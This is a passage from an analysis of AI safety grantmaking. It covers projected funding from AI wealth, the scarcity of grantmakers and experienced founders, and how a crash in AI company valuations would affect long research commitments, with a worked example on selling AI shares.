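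Resolution expects more from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that all new giving from AI wealth will total at least $37 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion a year, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), but his projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Much of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

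80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion on AI safety in total by mid-2026, and that the field could soon receive that much every year. If returns are logarithmic in cumulative spending, one such year would roughly halve the value of the next dollar, which gives existing funders a reason to spend before the new donors arrive.

Funders may not find enough people to spend the money on. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If the field directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average, or $83 million to $167 million if it directed $5 billion. A grantmaker with that much to allocate has little time to judge an obscure theory and will be tempted to make a few very large grants to well-known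 organisations.

Experienced founders are scarce too. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, aimed at critical problems that "no one owns". Funders can pay for junior researchers to work under people who have run a research group for ten years, but they cannot quickly produce more people with that experience. Resolution does not plan to hire junior researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders worry that this will leave fewer opportunities for young researchers, and have asked for ideas about postdoc-like jobs for people with their own research agendas.

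Because of this shortage, small projects are also useful as training. A researcher who runs an 18-month grant with two assistants learns to hire, to plan and to abandon bad ideas, and may be ready to lead a protected bet when more money arrives. A funder that expects its budget to grow fivefold in two years could therefore give more to small projects now than the in-time probabilities alone would justify, and treat part of the cost as training.

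### If AI valuations crash

The new money depends on how much AI companies are worth. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the grant platform Manifund, prepared *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) for a meeting on AI safety strategy. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10 per cent, but the commenter would have guessed higher.

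Chen suspects that the field's older donors are also heavily exposed to AI, and names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. In 2025, he and Cari Tuna moved that stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, but its value to charity still depends on Anthropic's share price.

If funding depends on the value of AI shares, the risk of a crash reduces the expected value of slow research by more than the crash's probability. If AI companies lose most of their value, a likely reason is that progress has slowed, which would give long projects time to finish. Suppose a crash has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the theory programme would have an 80 per cent chance of being in time if it did. Those cases supply 8 percentage points of the programme's overall 24 per cent chance.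 If its grant would collapse along with AI shares, the programme therefore loses a third of its expected value. The testing projects lose much less, since they will usually have spent their money before a crash.

Committing the money early protects against this only if the funder also takes it out of AI shares. Suppose a foundation owns $100 million of AI shares and promises the theory programme $16 million over eight years. The table compares keeping everything in shares with selling $16 million of them now and holding the cash.

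| What happens to AI shares | Total if it keeps them all | Total if it sells $16 million now |
|---|---|---|
| They double | $200 million | $184 million |
| They fall by 80% | $20 million | $32.8 million |

If AI booms, selling costs the foundation 8 per cent of its money, but it would still be rich and might have little time to spend it. If AI crashes, selling leaves the foundation 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise be, and it can still pay the theory team in full. Without the sale, it would have $20 million left after a crash, and keeping its promise to the team would take most of that.

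One person who replied to Chen suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth less after one. AI would probably be less dangerous in the near future, and the field would have longer to raise money. But fewer donors would be left. If the field's yearly funding fell by 80 per cent and returns were logarithmic in yearly spending, each remaining dollar would do five times as much good, provided the work was equally important. Funding would be worth less only if the importance of the work also fell by more than 80 per cent.

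A crash could happen without AI progress slowing. Chen mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. Cheap competitors could also destroy the leading companies' profits while the technology kept improving. In those cases donors would be poorer and the theory programme would have no extra time. The argument for early commitment requires only that crashes and slow progress tend to go together, but these cases would make the "one third" above too high.

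Having several funders helps less than it seems to. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments from five main supporters to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, and says this will help it survive changes in funding. Resolution has a single funder, so it is more exposed to one foundation changing its mind. But FAR.AI's supporters include a fund that Tallinn finances, a fund backed by an association of AI companies, and Coefficient Giving, and a crash could hit all three at once.

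The field lost a major donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and effective altruist philanthropy is still recovering, according to Dina (2026) in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. A research team cannot yet rely on a founder's pledge to give away shares over many years. A donor who wants to support the theory programme could therefore give it all eight years of funding when the lock-up on employees' shares ends in the spring, and let the small projects depend on later share prices.
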